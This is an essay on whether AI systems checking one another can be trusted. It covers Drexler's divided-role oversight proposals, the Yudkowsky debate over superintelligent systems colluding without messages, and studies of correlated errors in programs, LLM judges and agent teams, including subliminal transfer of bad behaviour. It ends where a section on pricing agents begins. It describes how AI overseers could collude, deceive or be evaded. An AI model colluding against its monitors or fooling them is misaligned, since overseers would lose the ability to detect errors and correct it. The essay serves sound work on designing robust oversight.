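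Drexler argued that very capable AI could be a large collection of services, each with a limited task, rather than a single mind with its own goals. His chapter on collusion discusses "oracles", systems that only answer questions. If people cannot tell whether an oracle's answer is honest, they could ask a second oracle to examine it. The usual objection was that the two would collude. Drexler thought that nobody had properly argued for this objection, and he quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's remark that the case for it "makes a lot of implicit assumptions".

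Drexler treats every component as potentially deceptive and looks for arrangements that produce honest answers anyway. He assumes that developers can build systems this capable and can control what information each one receives in training and in use. The second assumption is more doubtful, and it is the target of several later objections.

### Proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing

In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler splits a large project into four jobs, much as a human organization would.

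| Job | Who does it | What it could mean at the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | AI models that compete to write plans and criticisms | Several models draft rules for opening the gates |
| Choosing | People, advised by AI systems that compete to find problems | The operator picks a rule |
| Executing | Specialised AI agents that each do a small part | A controller moves the gates as the rule requires |
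| Overseeing | Other AI systems that monitor the work and report to people | A separate system compares the gates' movements with the rule |

Dividing the work prevents a model from adopting a bad plan it wrote and an agent from rewriting the plan it carries out. The operator would have to choose the rule before the flood season, since a flood may leave no time for the models to debate.

People are a possible weak point, because they choose among plans they may not fully understand. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who face a stream of AI outputs may start to trust them by default, or approve them out of fatigue. They suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and adding known errors to the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. For example, the dam's operator could include among the proposals a rule that would flood the farms.

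### Six conditions that help or hinder collusion

The 2019 report lists five conditions that help systems collude and five opposite conditions that hinder them. Drexler added communication in 2022, and the later essay gives all six. The last column below applies them to the dam's three firms.

| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | At the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many | Three |
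| Sensitivity to defectors | Some of the actors are enough | One refusal ruins the scheme | Depends on the harm |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Different jobs, but perhaps one base model and the same penalty for false alarms |
| Communication | Any actor can reach any other | Few and limited channels | A sends data to B, and B sends forecasts to C |
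| Repetition | Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | Single decisions, mostly hidden | Hourly decisions for years, with the gates in plain view |
| Common knowledge | Everyone knows the situation, and knows that the others know it | Each actor knows little beyond its task | All three firms know the contract and one another's roles |

The number of actors matters mainly when one refusal is enough to stop a scheme. Suppose each system independently has a 90% chance of joining in. If the scheme needs every system, it succeeds 73% of the time with three systems but only 12% with twenty. If it needs just a majority of the twenty, it is almost certain to succeed. Dictators who keep their inner circles small seem to understand that a coup doesn't need everyone in the palace, and that a larger circle makes it easier for a plotter to find enough allies.

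A rule that lets any one critic block a plan will block more sound plans as critics are added. If each critic wrongly objects to 2% of sound plans, again independently, three critics will block about 6% of them and twenty will block 33%. People would then have to review many false objections, which risks the fatigue that Reid and colleagues describe.

Similar AI systems can collude more easily because each can predict what the others will do and they may have the same goals. Drexler proposes giving AI critics different training and opposed goals, for instance by rewarding them for finding real faults in other systems' plans.

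Limits on communication make it hard for AI systems to agree on a lie. Two forecasters that honestly describe the same river can both report a five-metre flood without being in contact, but two that invent their figures separately will probably contradict each other.

Repeated decisions let colluding systems reward loyalty and punish betrayal. Suppose two systems each gain 3 from every joint deception. If one exposes the other, it gains 5 that time, but each then gains only 1 from every later decision. With a single decision, exposure yields more. If each decision has a chance r of being followed by another, the expected gain is 3/(1 − r) from continued collusion and 5 + r/(1 − r) from exposure, so collusion yields at least as much once r reaches one half. Drexler would therefore use fixed models that remember nothing from one question to the next, so that each decision is effectively the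 last.

Finally, a system willing to collude must know whether the others are willing too. If C cannot tell whether a suspicious forecast came from B or from the operator as a test, going along with it is risky.

Drexler thinks engineers would want most of the conditions that hinder collusion even if they were not worried about collusion. Several competing proposals usually give a better answer than one, critics catch ordinary mistakes, and a fixed model gives stable results.

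The three firms at the dam meet few of these conditions. If opening the gates requires three separate approvals, one refusal would stop a malicious opening, but not a scheme to keep the gates shut. Even if the operator erased the models' memory after every decision, C could still tell from the position of the gates what happened an hour earlier, and the firms' employees would remember the earlier decisions.

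Adding forecasters and critics with their own evidence would help more. Twenty software critics are cheap to run, but if they are copies of one model, they may all join a scheme or all refuse. If each has a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all twenty join would then be close to 90%, compared with about 12% if they decided independently.

### Cooperation without messages

When Drexler republished his argument in 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the standard case against it. He thought it arrogant for people to expect that they could make twenty far more intelligent systems betray one another when all the systems would do better by cooperating.

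The systems might be able to cooperate without exchanging messages. Each could consider the range of systems it might be dealing with, estimate how likely they are to cooperate, and cooperate itself if the estimate is high enough. If they all reason this way, blocking communication between them would do little to prevent cooperation. People could not join the bargain because they cannot predict the systems well enough. Yudkowsky added that if people could predict them that well, they could deal safely with one system and would not need several to check one another.

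Drexler replied that he had claimed only that some workable arrangement exists, so an example of one that fails does not refute him. To dismiss the whole approach, a critic would need something like a proof that every arrangement fails, with its assumptions stated. The 2019 report had also considered a worst case in which isolated systems infer that others like them exist and decide to collude. Drexler argued that systems clever enough to do this would also infer that specialised critics and judges unlike themselves exist, and would conclude that deception was risky or impossible.

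Yudkowsky did not offer a proof. He accepted that some set of twenty superintelligent systems would fail to cooperate, but doubted that developers could find such a set with present training methods, which produce systems whose inner workings nobody understands.

Drexler is right that no one has shown collusion to be inevitable. But an operator needs to know that a particular arrangement will work, not just that some possible design would. Another critic similarly argued that people choosing between approaches to safety have to consider which are likely to succeed. Drexler agreed, and said that dividing work among systems would complement efforts to make each system trustworthy.

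### Giving the systems opposed goals

One response to Yudkowsky is to build systems with different goals. He answered that such systems would still gain by cooperating unless their goals were almost exactly opposed. For example, if people will shut down two systems unless the systems cooperate to prevent it, both gain by cooperating because each then has an even chance of ending up in control.

| | Wins control | The other wins | Both shut down | Expected value of cooperating |
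|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different goals | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exactly opposed goals | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Two systems with different goals each prefer the gamble to being shut down, unless their goals are exactly opposed, in which case neither gains anything from it. Yudkowsky doubted that developers could set a system's goals that precisely.

The example assumes that the two systems would most naturally ally with each other. Another participant in the debate objected that either one might ally with people against the other, particularly if its goals partly matched theirs. A third pointed out that people would stop using a system they caught lying, so each system has reason to expose the others before it is exposed. This last argument is much closer to Drexler's own, which holds even if the systems could gain from colluding, as long as the risk that one of them defects outweighs the potential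 gain.

Yudkowsky was more willing to believe that weaker systems would fail to cooperate, but asked what use they would be if someone built stronger ones a few months later. Drexler suggested using the weaker systems for engineering, strategic planning and exercises in which some systems attack and others defend, so that people could build strong defences before the more dangerous systems arrived.

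Yudkowsky preferred a single system that worked on one narrow engineering problem and knew nothing about minds. An alarm would shut the project down if the system began to reason about people or other AIs. AIs that police one another have to reason about deception, which he would least want an untrustworthy system to understand. This is a serious drawback of using AI critics to detect lies, but it matters less for a critic that only checks whether a flood forecast fits the rainfall.

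### Copies, networks and shared knowledge

Other critics accepted the general idea but doubted that real systems would meet Drexler's conditions. Copies of one model might cooperate because each expects the others to choose as it does. Drexler's first answer was to use different systems for the most important roles, such as proposer and critic. Where copies are unavoidable, designers should count them as a single source of information. Designers can also withhold a shared clock, to make joint action harder to time, and block the messages that copies would need to coordinate on anything new. They can save a copy's state and run it many times under different conditions, which makes a lie harder to maintain under repeated questioning.

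Critics also expected companies to connect their models to the internet, because companies make money from them there, and this would make the models hard to isolate. They added that language models are trained on large amounts of shared text, so it may be hard to keep them from learning about their general situation. Drexler replied that some channels will leak and some models will have too much information, but that each problem weakens only one of six mechanisms, and only in some systems. He also accepted that some tasks need large models with broad knowledge.

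This reply is less reassuring if one product weakens several mechanisms at once. A company might use a single language model as proposer, critic and overseer, with internet access and memory that persists between tasks. The three systems would then have the same training and much the same knowledge, and could communicate with one another and remember earlier dealings. Those four conditions favour collusion, as does the small number of systems, so five of the six conditions would favour it.

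Companies may find this arrangement attractive because it needs only one supplier. In a later summary of what he calls role architectures, Drexler argued that language models can readily play diverse roles. Instructions can make one model act as an author in one place and an auditor in another, but they do not change what the model learned in training, so they provide less diversity than a separately built auditor would.

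### Large groups and pairs

A view between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's is that careful design could make collusion very unlikely in a large group, but that two systems playing against each other would become almost certain to collude as they grew more capable. Each system in a pair has only one other to predict, and there is no third to expose them. The warning about pairs applies less to Drexler's large groups than to the many products in which developers already have one model check another's work.

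People who hold this view also favour methods in which a clever system can affect how fast an answer arrives but not whether it is correct. For example, a search program may use an AI model's suggestions about where to look first, but accept an answer only after proving it meets the requirements. If several models colluded to give bad suggestions, they would slow the search without getting a false answer accepted. The dam's operator could let AI models propose an order for opening the gates, then have a simple program reject any order that would raise the river above a set level downstream. The program could still be wrong if its data came from a stuck gauge.

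Some of this disagreement is logical, such as whether one failed arrangement counts against all of them. The rest depends on premises that experiments could test:

- **Prediction.** Yudkowsky's argument requires separately built systems to predict one another well enough to cooperate without messages. Researchers could put systems in separate rooms, so to speak, and pay them only if their lies match.
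- **Diversity.** Drexler's argument requires systems from different developers to behave differently when it matters, including when they make mistakes.
- **Opposition.** A model that developers trained to find faults must keep reporting them when silence would pay better.
- **Isolation.** Operators must be able to keep channels closed in commercial products for years, as well as in a laboratory for an afternoon.

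A favourable result with today's models might not hold for the much more capable systems that Yudkowsky and Drexler were mainly arguing about.

### Design advice from human practice

By 2026, researchers were turning the general idea into advice for companies that use AI agents. Idowu and colleagues take the methods that governments and businesses use against cartels and corruption and look for an AI equivalent of each.

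Their advice on oversight resembles the accountants' rule. The team that trains agents for performance should not set the threshold for a monitor to report collusion or decide when to impose a penalty. Outside auditors should examine the system's records and training changes, and should test it for collusion before the company expands its use. Some audits should be random, so that agents cannot behave well only when they expect one. An auditor can also replay an episode with the messages removed. If the agents still act together, blocking their messages will not solve the problem.

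Rotation addresses Drexler's condition about repetition. A company can change the agents' partners, their model versions or the systems that oversee them, so that no group stays together long enough to settle into a pattern. At the dam, the operator might draw firm C's replacement each month from a pool of four companies. The operator would need to find four capable companies and test every new version before relying on it.

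Another proposal copies the leniency that competition authorities offer to the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN revealed a European cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion. An AI platform could similarly spare the first agent that reports a scheme and hands over its records. Idowu and colleagues see several problems with this. Agents might make false reports against rivals, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. An agent may also have learned to collude without any internal representation of doing so, which would leave it with nothing to report. And if designers restrict communication, as Drexler recommends, an agent may have no way to report a scheme.

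Reid and colleagues write from the perspective of a company whose agents deal with other companies' agents. Their August 2026 framework neither commits the Australian government to action nor makes policy recommendations. They note that collusion usually benefits the companies whose agents collude and harms customers. Those companies have little reason to add controls voluntarily, so a shared agreement should require them.

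Reid and colleagues also want companies to test their agents together, because agents that are safe separately may not be safe in combination. At the dam, none of the three firms could do this alone, since B cannot run C's model. The operator could host a copy of the whole chain and feed it simulated floods, including some with a stuck gauge.

Most of this advice is untested in AI systems. Idowu and colleagues call their analysis mainly conceptual and did no experiments. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests of agent groups use simplified simulations, which may differ widely from real use.

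| Advice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Keep oversight separate from operation | A proposal for AI, drawn from human institutions |
| Rotate partners, versions and overseers | Mostly a proposal |
| Bring in outside auditors | A proposal for AI; in Gujarat, changing who hired, paid and checked human auditors made their reports more accurate |
| Use models from different providers | In simulated markets, varied pricing agents colluded less |
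| Penalise signs of collusion | Worked on simple pricing programs in a simulation |
| Test all companies' agents together | A proposal, with some test environments under development |

Reid and colleagues cite two studies relevant to dividing work between proposers, executors and critics. In the first, by Barrak, one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A critic may therefore not provide a useful check, even when no agent is trying to deceive anyone. In the second study, adding one persuasive, hostile agent to a debate cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Drexler's large groups depend on one honest critic being enough to stop a bad plan, but open debate also lets a dishonest member talk the others out of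 a good answer.

A mistake can spread even among models from different companies. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, were organising an event. They included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The o3 agent invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as evidence that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

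Reid and colleagues conclude that a mix of models can weaken such a cascade but not prevent it. A label showing who had created the file and what evidence they had used might have exposed the mistake sooner. The episode was an honest error in a single group, so it provides little evidence about whether capable systems would collude. It also did not test Drexler's design, because the agents shared a chat and a file system, kept their memories and worked together over many days.

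## Whether separately built systems make separate mistakes

The critics in Drexler's proposal are useful only if they notice what the proposer missed, and the obvious way to get such critics is to use different developers. Software engineers tried the same approach with human programmers decades ago. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs every version, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a vote among three good programs will almost never be wrong. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

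### One missile problem, 27 programs

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

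Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each one, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from the other program's.

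Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. The worst failed 9,656 times, or just under 1%. But they often failed together:

| Programs that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

That makes 1,255 tests on which at least two programs failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data. Knight and Leveson calculated that the observed number was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

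Classmates' shared habits do not explain the excess, because programs from different universities also failed together. In a million tests, one Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. By chance, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. In the preliminary analysis, every fault that programs had in common appeared at both universities.

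Many of the shared faults were subtle errors in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after other researchers used it.

Majority voting still helped a good deal. The average program failed on 0.0007 of the tests, while the average group of three programs failed on 0.00004, about an eighteenth as many. If the programs had failed independently, the group's rate would have been about 0.000001. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have been right to expect an improvement, but would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of nearly 40.

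### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that the experiment had measured a casual process and "classroom programmers", and that a disciplined method would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to a UCLA study in which two-person teams wrote six versions of a flight-control program, each in a different language. The study found 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only two of those faults were identical.

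Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed at the same time. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, as several had in Knight and Leveson's own experiment. They also thought the 64-page UCLA specification fixed so much of the design that the programmers had little room to differ. As for quality, their programs failed far less often than those in the only earlier UCLA study to publish individual failure rates, although that study may have used harder test cases.

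*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports a repeat of the experiment by a group that included both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly. This is better evidence than either side's arguments. Researchers at four universities, working with NASA, produced 20 programs from another specification. The average program failed on 0.6% of the tests and the average group of three on 0.02%, and the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

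Knight and Leveson showed only that failures were not independent across versions of one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They concluded that nobody should rely on N-version programming for extreme reliability where lives are at stake, but they did not call it useless. They also noted that hardly anyone had checked whether the money spent on multiple versions would do more good if spent on testing.

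### Why teams that never speak fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible teams whose program would fail on input x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that the programs will meet, the chance of a joint failure is

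E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what an engineer would calculate by assuming independence. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the teams' systems will fail together more often than they would by chance, even if the teams have never met.

Suppose half the floods at the dam come from rain and half from melting snow. Two teams build forecasting models separately, and each model misses a tenth of all floods.

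| | Chance of missing a rain flood | Chance of missing a snowmelt flood | Average chance for one model | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Snowmelt is harder | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the teams' errors are still independent for any given kind of flood. But any flood the first model missed must have been a snowmelt flood, so the chance that the second model missed it too is 0.2 rather than 0.1. The beta-factor calculation takes the shared portion of the misses as given, while this result explains where some of it comes from.

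On very hard inputs, a majority vote can be wrong more often than a single team. If 60% of teams would get a certain flood wrong, the majority of three teams picked at random will get it wrong 64.8% of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams come from one population, so the teams find the same inputs hard. An operator can try to avoid this by choosing teams whose methods have different weaknesses. If the second team used a method that never missed a snowmelt flood but missed a fifth of rain floods, each model would still miss a tenth of all floods, but the two would never miss the same one. That is much better than if their misses were independent. Separate companies may well use the same method, though.

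### The experiment again, with coding agents

AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 missile specification to 23 models running in five coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 also passed all of a further million tests.

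At least two programs failed on each of 429 tests, compared with about 115 tests expected by chance. Most of the failing programs had made the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are nearly in a line, that circle is enormous, although a small one would contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools. Pairs of failing programs from different tools failed on exactly the same tests slightly less often (87 of 158 pairs) than pairs from the same tool (34 of 52).

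Ron and colleagues consider the method useful anyway, because voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all individual failures, and two correct programs will always outvote it. Voting helped much less with the circle mistake, because a vote can't remove a mistake that most of the group shares. About 32% of the groups of three failed at least once, compared with 44% of single programs, and those groups typically failed 419 times, about as often as a typical failing program did alone.

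A single specification might be unusual, so a broader study helps. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems and twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several small open models. They measured the improvement from a majority vote as a share of the improvement that independent failures would allow.

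| Programs in the vote | Share of possible gain, one model | Share of possible gain, at least two models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Mixing models therefore recovered much more of the gain than using one model repeatedly, but still less than half of it. Asking for a different programming language made a smaller difference, and rewording the prompt made almost none. Among pairs of models, failures overlapped least between OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They overlapped about three times as much, on the study's scale, between two of the weaker models.

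Using different models did not make up for using weaker ones. Groups of three from one model solved 92% of problems and mixed groups solved 90%, probably because the strongest models contributed more of the single-model groups. The overlap also grew on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed. This is a problem for the dam's operator, who most needs a second opinion during an extreme flood.

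### The same wrong answer from hundreds of models

Programs either pass or fail a test, but a language model can be wrong in many ways. If two models give different wrong answers, the user can at least tell that there is a problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

The multiple-choice results came from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

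| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The chance level is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options rather than four. For a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated a quarter of the pairs by hand and compared how far the models' ratings differed from the human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between those differences was about 0.65.

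Suppose firms B and D each answer a fifth of the operator's questions wrongly, and whether one is wrong is unrelated to whether the other is. Both will be wrong on 4% of questions. At Helm's rate of agreement, they will give the same wrong answer on 2.4% of questions, and comparing their answers will not reveal those errors. If they chose among the wrong answers at random, they would give the same wrong answer on 1.3%.

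Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most. The last row below is the sum of the coefficients for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Feature of the pair | Helm | Hugging Face | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.02 | +0.07 | +0.02 (could be chance) |
| Same architecture | not measured | +0.08 | not measured |
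| Both more accurate | +0.14 | +0.05 | +0.09 |

Buying from two companies avoids the effect of a shared developer, but on Helm the effect of accuracy is about six times as large. An operator who chooses the two best models on the market, from different companies, may get a pair whose errors are more alike than those of two mediocre models from the same company.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. Test writers include wrong answers that look right, so people would also agree on them more often than chance. And if the answer key is wrong, the most accurate models will all be marked as making the same mistake. This is again Eckhardt and Lee's point that an input can be hard for everyone. But it shouldn't reassure the operator much, because real floods can be misleading too.

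None of these results show collusion. Each model answered alone, could not see the others' answers and gained nothing by matching them. To show collusion, researchers would need evidence that a model behaves differently because of what another model does or might do. Two models with completely different errors could still collude, for instance to keep a price high. The distinction affects the remedy, because limiting communication between B and D may prevent them from agreeing on a lie but does not correct a mistake that both learned before the operator started using them.

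Shared errors can still produce an outcome that looks coordinated. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but applying elsewhere does not help an applicant whom the models misjudge.

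### Judges that prefer models like themselves

The overlap is a bigger problem when one model grades another, because a judge without an answer key tends to accept an answer it would have given itself, including a wrong one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this favours similar models.

They first needed a measure of similarity that good models would not inflate simply by being right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. An existing measure, error consistency, is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

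k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If the two models match on 91% of questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. They then miss 5.5% of the questions together instead of 1%. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues had nine open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Ministral families judge 39 models' answers to thousands of difficult questions. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of this was deserved, since good models resemble good judges. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and it tended to be weaker for larger judges. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large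 Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

They also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, which agrees with Kim's regression. When a stronger model was trained on labels from a weaker one, it improved more if the two had started out with different knowledge.

Those judges are now old, but newer ones from competing vendors show the same pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with two products of another type, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return only a probability for each permitted answer. Given that difference, one might have expected them to make mistakes on different items. All five judged the same 5,003 items, including chemistry answers, essays by language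 learners and chatbot replies to health questions.

Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's most confident errors. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three vendors repeated the errors too. Sending uncertain cases from Jev or the Decider to a language model saved money but never raised accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

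A model's most confident errors are a severe test, because the wrong answer probably looks obvious in those cases. Some may not be errors, since the human raters followed different instructions from the AI judges on most of the items and often disagreed among themselves. The judges may therefore share a standard that the raters did not. Either way, adding a second or third vendor won't help an operator who wants the human standard much, because the new vendors will mostly repeat the first verdict.

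### What mixed teams gained

In the studies above, each model worked alone. Agents in a team also read one another's answers, which can help them correct mistakes or lead them all to make the same one.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimated how many independent members a debating team is really worth. If N agents have an average correlation of ρ between their answers, the effective number is

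N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Thirty agents with a correlation of 0.85 count as about 1.2 uncorrelated agents. The teams answered difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard), mathematical word problems (GSM-Hard) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Some teams used only a small Qwen model, and others had equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents.

| Task | Correlation, Qwen only | Correlation, mixed team | Effective number in 30, Qwen only | Effective number in 30, mixed team |
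|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 0.85 | 0.54 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.57 | 0.35 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| GPQA | 0.81 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Models from the same family agreed with each other more than models from different families did, in every combination. Mixing families was the only change Bertalanič and Fortuna found that raised the ceiling on these teams, but a mixed team of 30 was still worth fewer than three independent members.

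The benefit of mixing models also depends on which single-model team the mixed team is compared with. On GPQA, Llama-only and Ministral-only teams had correlations of 0.55 and 0.57, no different from the mixed team's. Mixing may have helped there mainly by replacing some of the Qwen agents. The measure also counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so a low effective number partly reflects agents knowing the answer.

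*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Apple and two universities, looked more directly at harm. The researchers used current open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Nemotron and Kimi families for three jobs, each over five rounds in which the agents saw a record of the discussion so far.

In the first job, one agent wrote code and four others reviewed it for security, correctness, speed and readability. Review reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But some flaws, such as code that lets an attacker redirect a visitor to another website, became more common among the programs that the reviewers approved. Ganesh and colleagues tried all six ways of pairing a writer built on one of three models with reviewers built on another, and the same flaws still got through.

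The second job was to assess résumés. The researchers instructed one evaluator to favour stereotypical candidates for two rounds, then removed the instruction. By then the other evaluators had picked up the bias, and they kept it, even in teams where each evaluator ran on a different model. The third job was to review 1,950 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The gap between the research fields that reviewers favoured most and least widened from round to round, including in teams that mixed models.

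These failures have two causes, which need different remedies. The bias in hiring spread through conversation, so hiding each evaluator's first answer from the others, as Reid and colleagues advise, should help. A security flaw that every model overlooks will remain even if the reviewers never communicate. An ordinary program that searches for known flaws, like the one Ganesh and colleagues used, might be a better reviewer in that case.

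### Common ancestors that a buyer cannot see

Two vendors' models can make the same mistakes because one was built from the other. Vendors sometimes disclose this. Perplexity's Decider, for example, is an adapted version of an open Qwen model, so a buyer who used a Qwen model to check it would be relying on a single model family from two suppliers.

In other cases, only the models' answers suggest a connection. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 questions that both missed, differing on about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. The cause could be a shared base model, shared training data or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records, but it is very unlikely to be chance.

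A developer can also train a model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. The student model learns the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. If firm C trained its model on several years of B's forecasts, and B's model had always underestimated snowmelt, C's model probably would too. An inspector who knew about the snowmelt problem could find it in the training data.

Some traits may pass from one model to another through data in which an inspector would find no sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a language model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Another model, which they had trained to behave badly, passed on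 some of its bad behaviour in the same way, even after they removed numbers with sinister associations.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student had different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could influence each other, which fits this pattern because they reportedly share a starting point despite their different names.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher differs from the common base by a small change δ in its parameters, and let J describe how the outputs on some set of prompts respond to small changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jδ. A student that starts at the same base and takes one small training step towards those outputs will change its parameters by a multiple of JᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

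δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|²,

which cannot be negative. Whatever the prompts are about, the step does not take the student away from the teacher, and usually brings it closer. A student with another base has a different J, and there is no reason for its step to point the same way.

This makes a shared base model riskier for the dam. If B's and C's models both come from model X, and C trains its model on B's outputs, C's model could acquire a tendency that nobody can find by reading the data. With unrelated base models, the operator would mainly have to worry about copying that is visible in the data.

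Suppliers may not know their models' full history, so the operator should also test whether the models miss the same floods. It could run both models on 200 past floods that neither has seen. If each misses 20, independent errors would give about 20 × 20 ÷ 200 = 2 shared misses, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 by the formula that Nogueira and colleagues use for programs. Eight shared misses would be strong evidence that the errors are connected, but the cause could be either common ancestry or that some floods are hard to predict.

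To tell these apart, the operator could run the same floods through a model that shares no origins with the first two, such as a physics-based simulation of the river. If the simulation catches most of the eight, the two models probably share a weakness that another kind of model would correct. If it misses them too, adding a gauge may help more than adding another model.

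## Pricing agents from different vendors

Competing sellers gain when they all charge more, even if they never agreed to do so, whereas two forecasting models gain nothing from missing the same flood. A market in which separate firms let separately built AI agents set their prices is therefore a good test of whether separate owners and vendors prevent coordination. Economists can measure the result by comparing the agents' prices with the prices they calculate for competing firms and for firms controlled by a single owner.

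### Why a high price can last without messages

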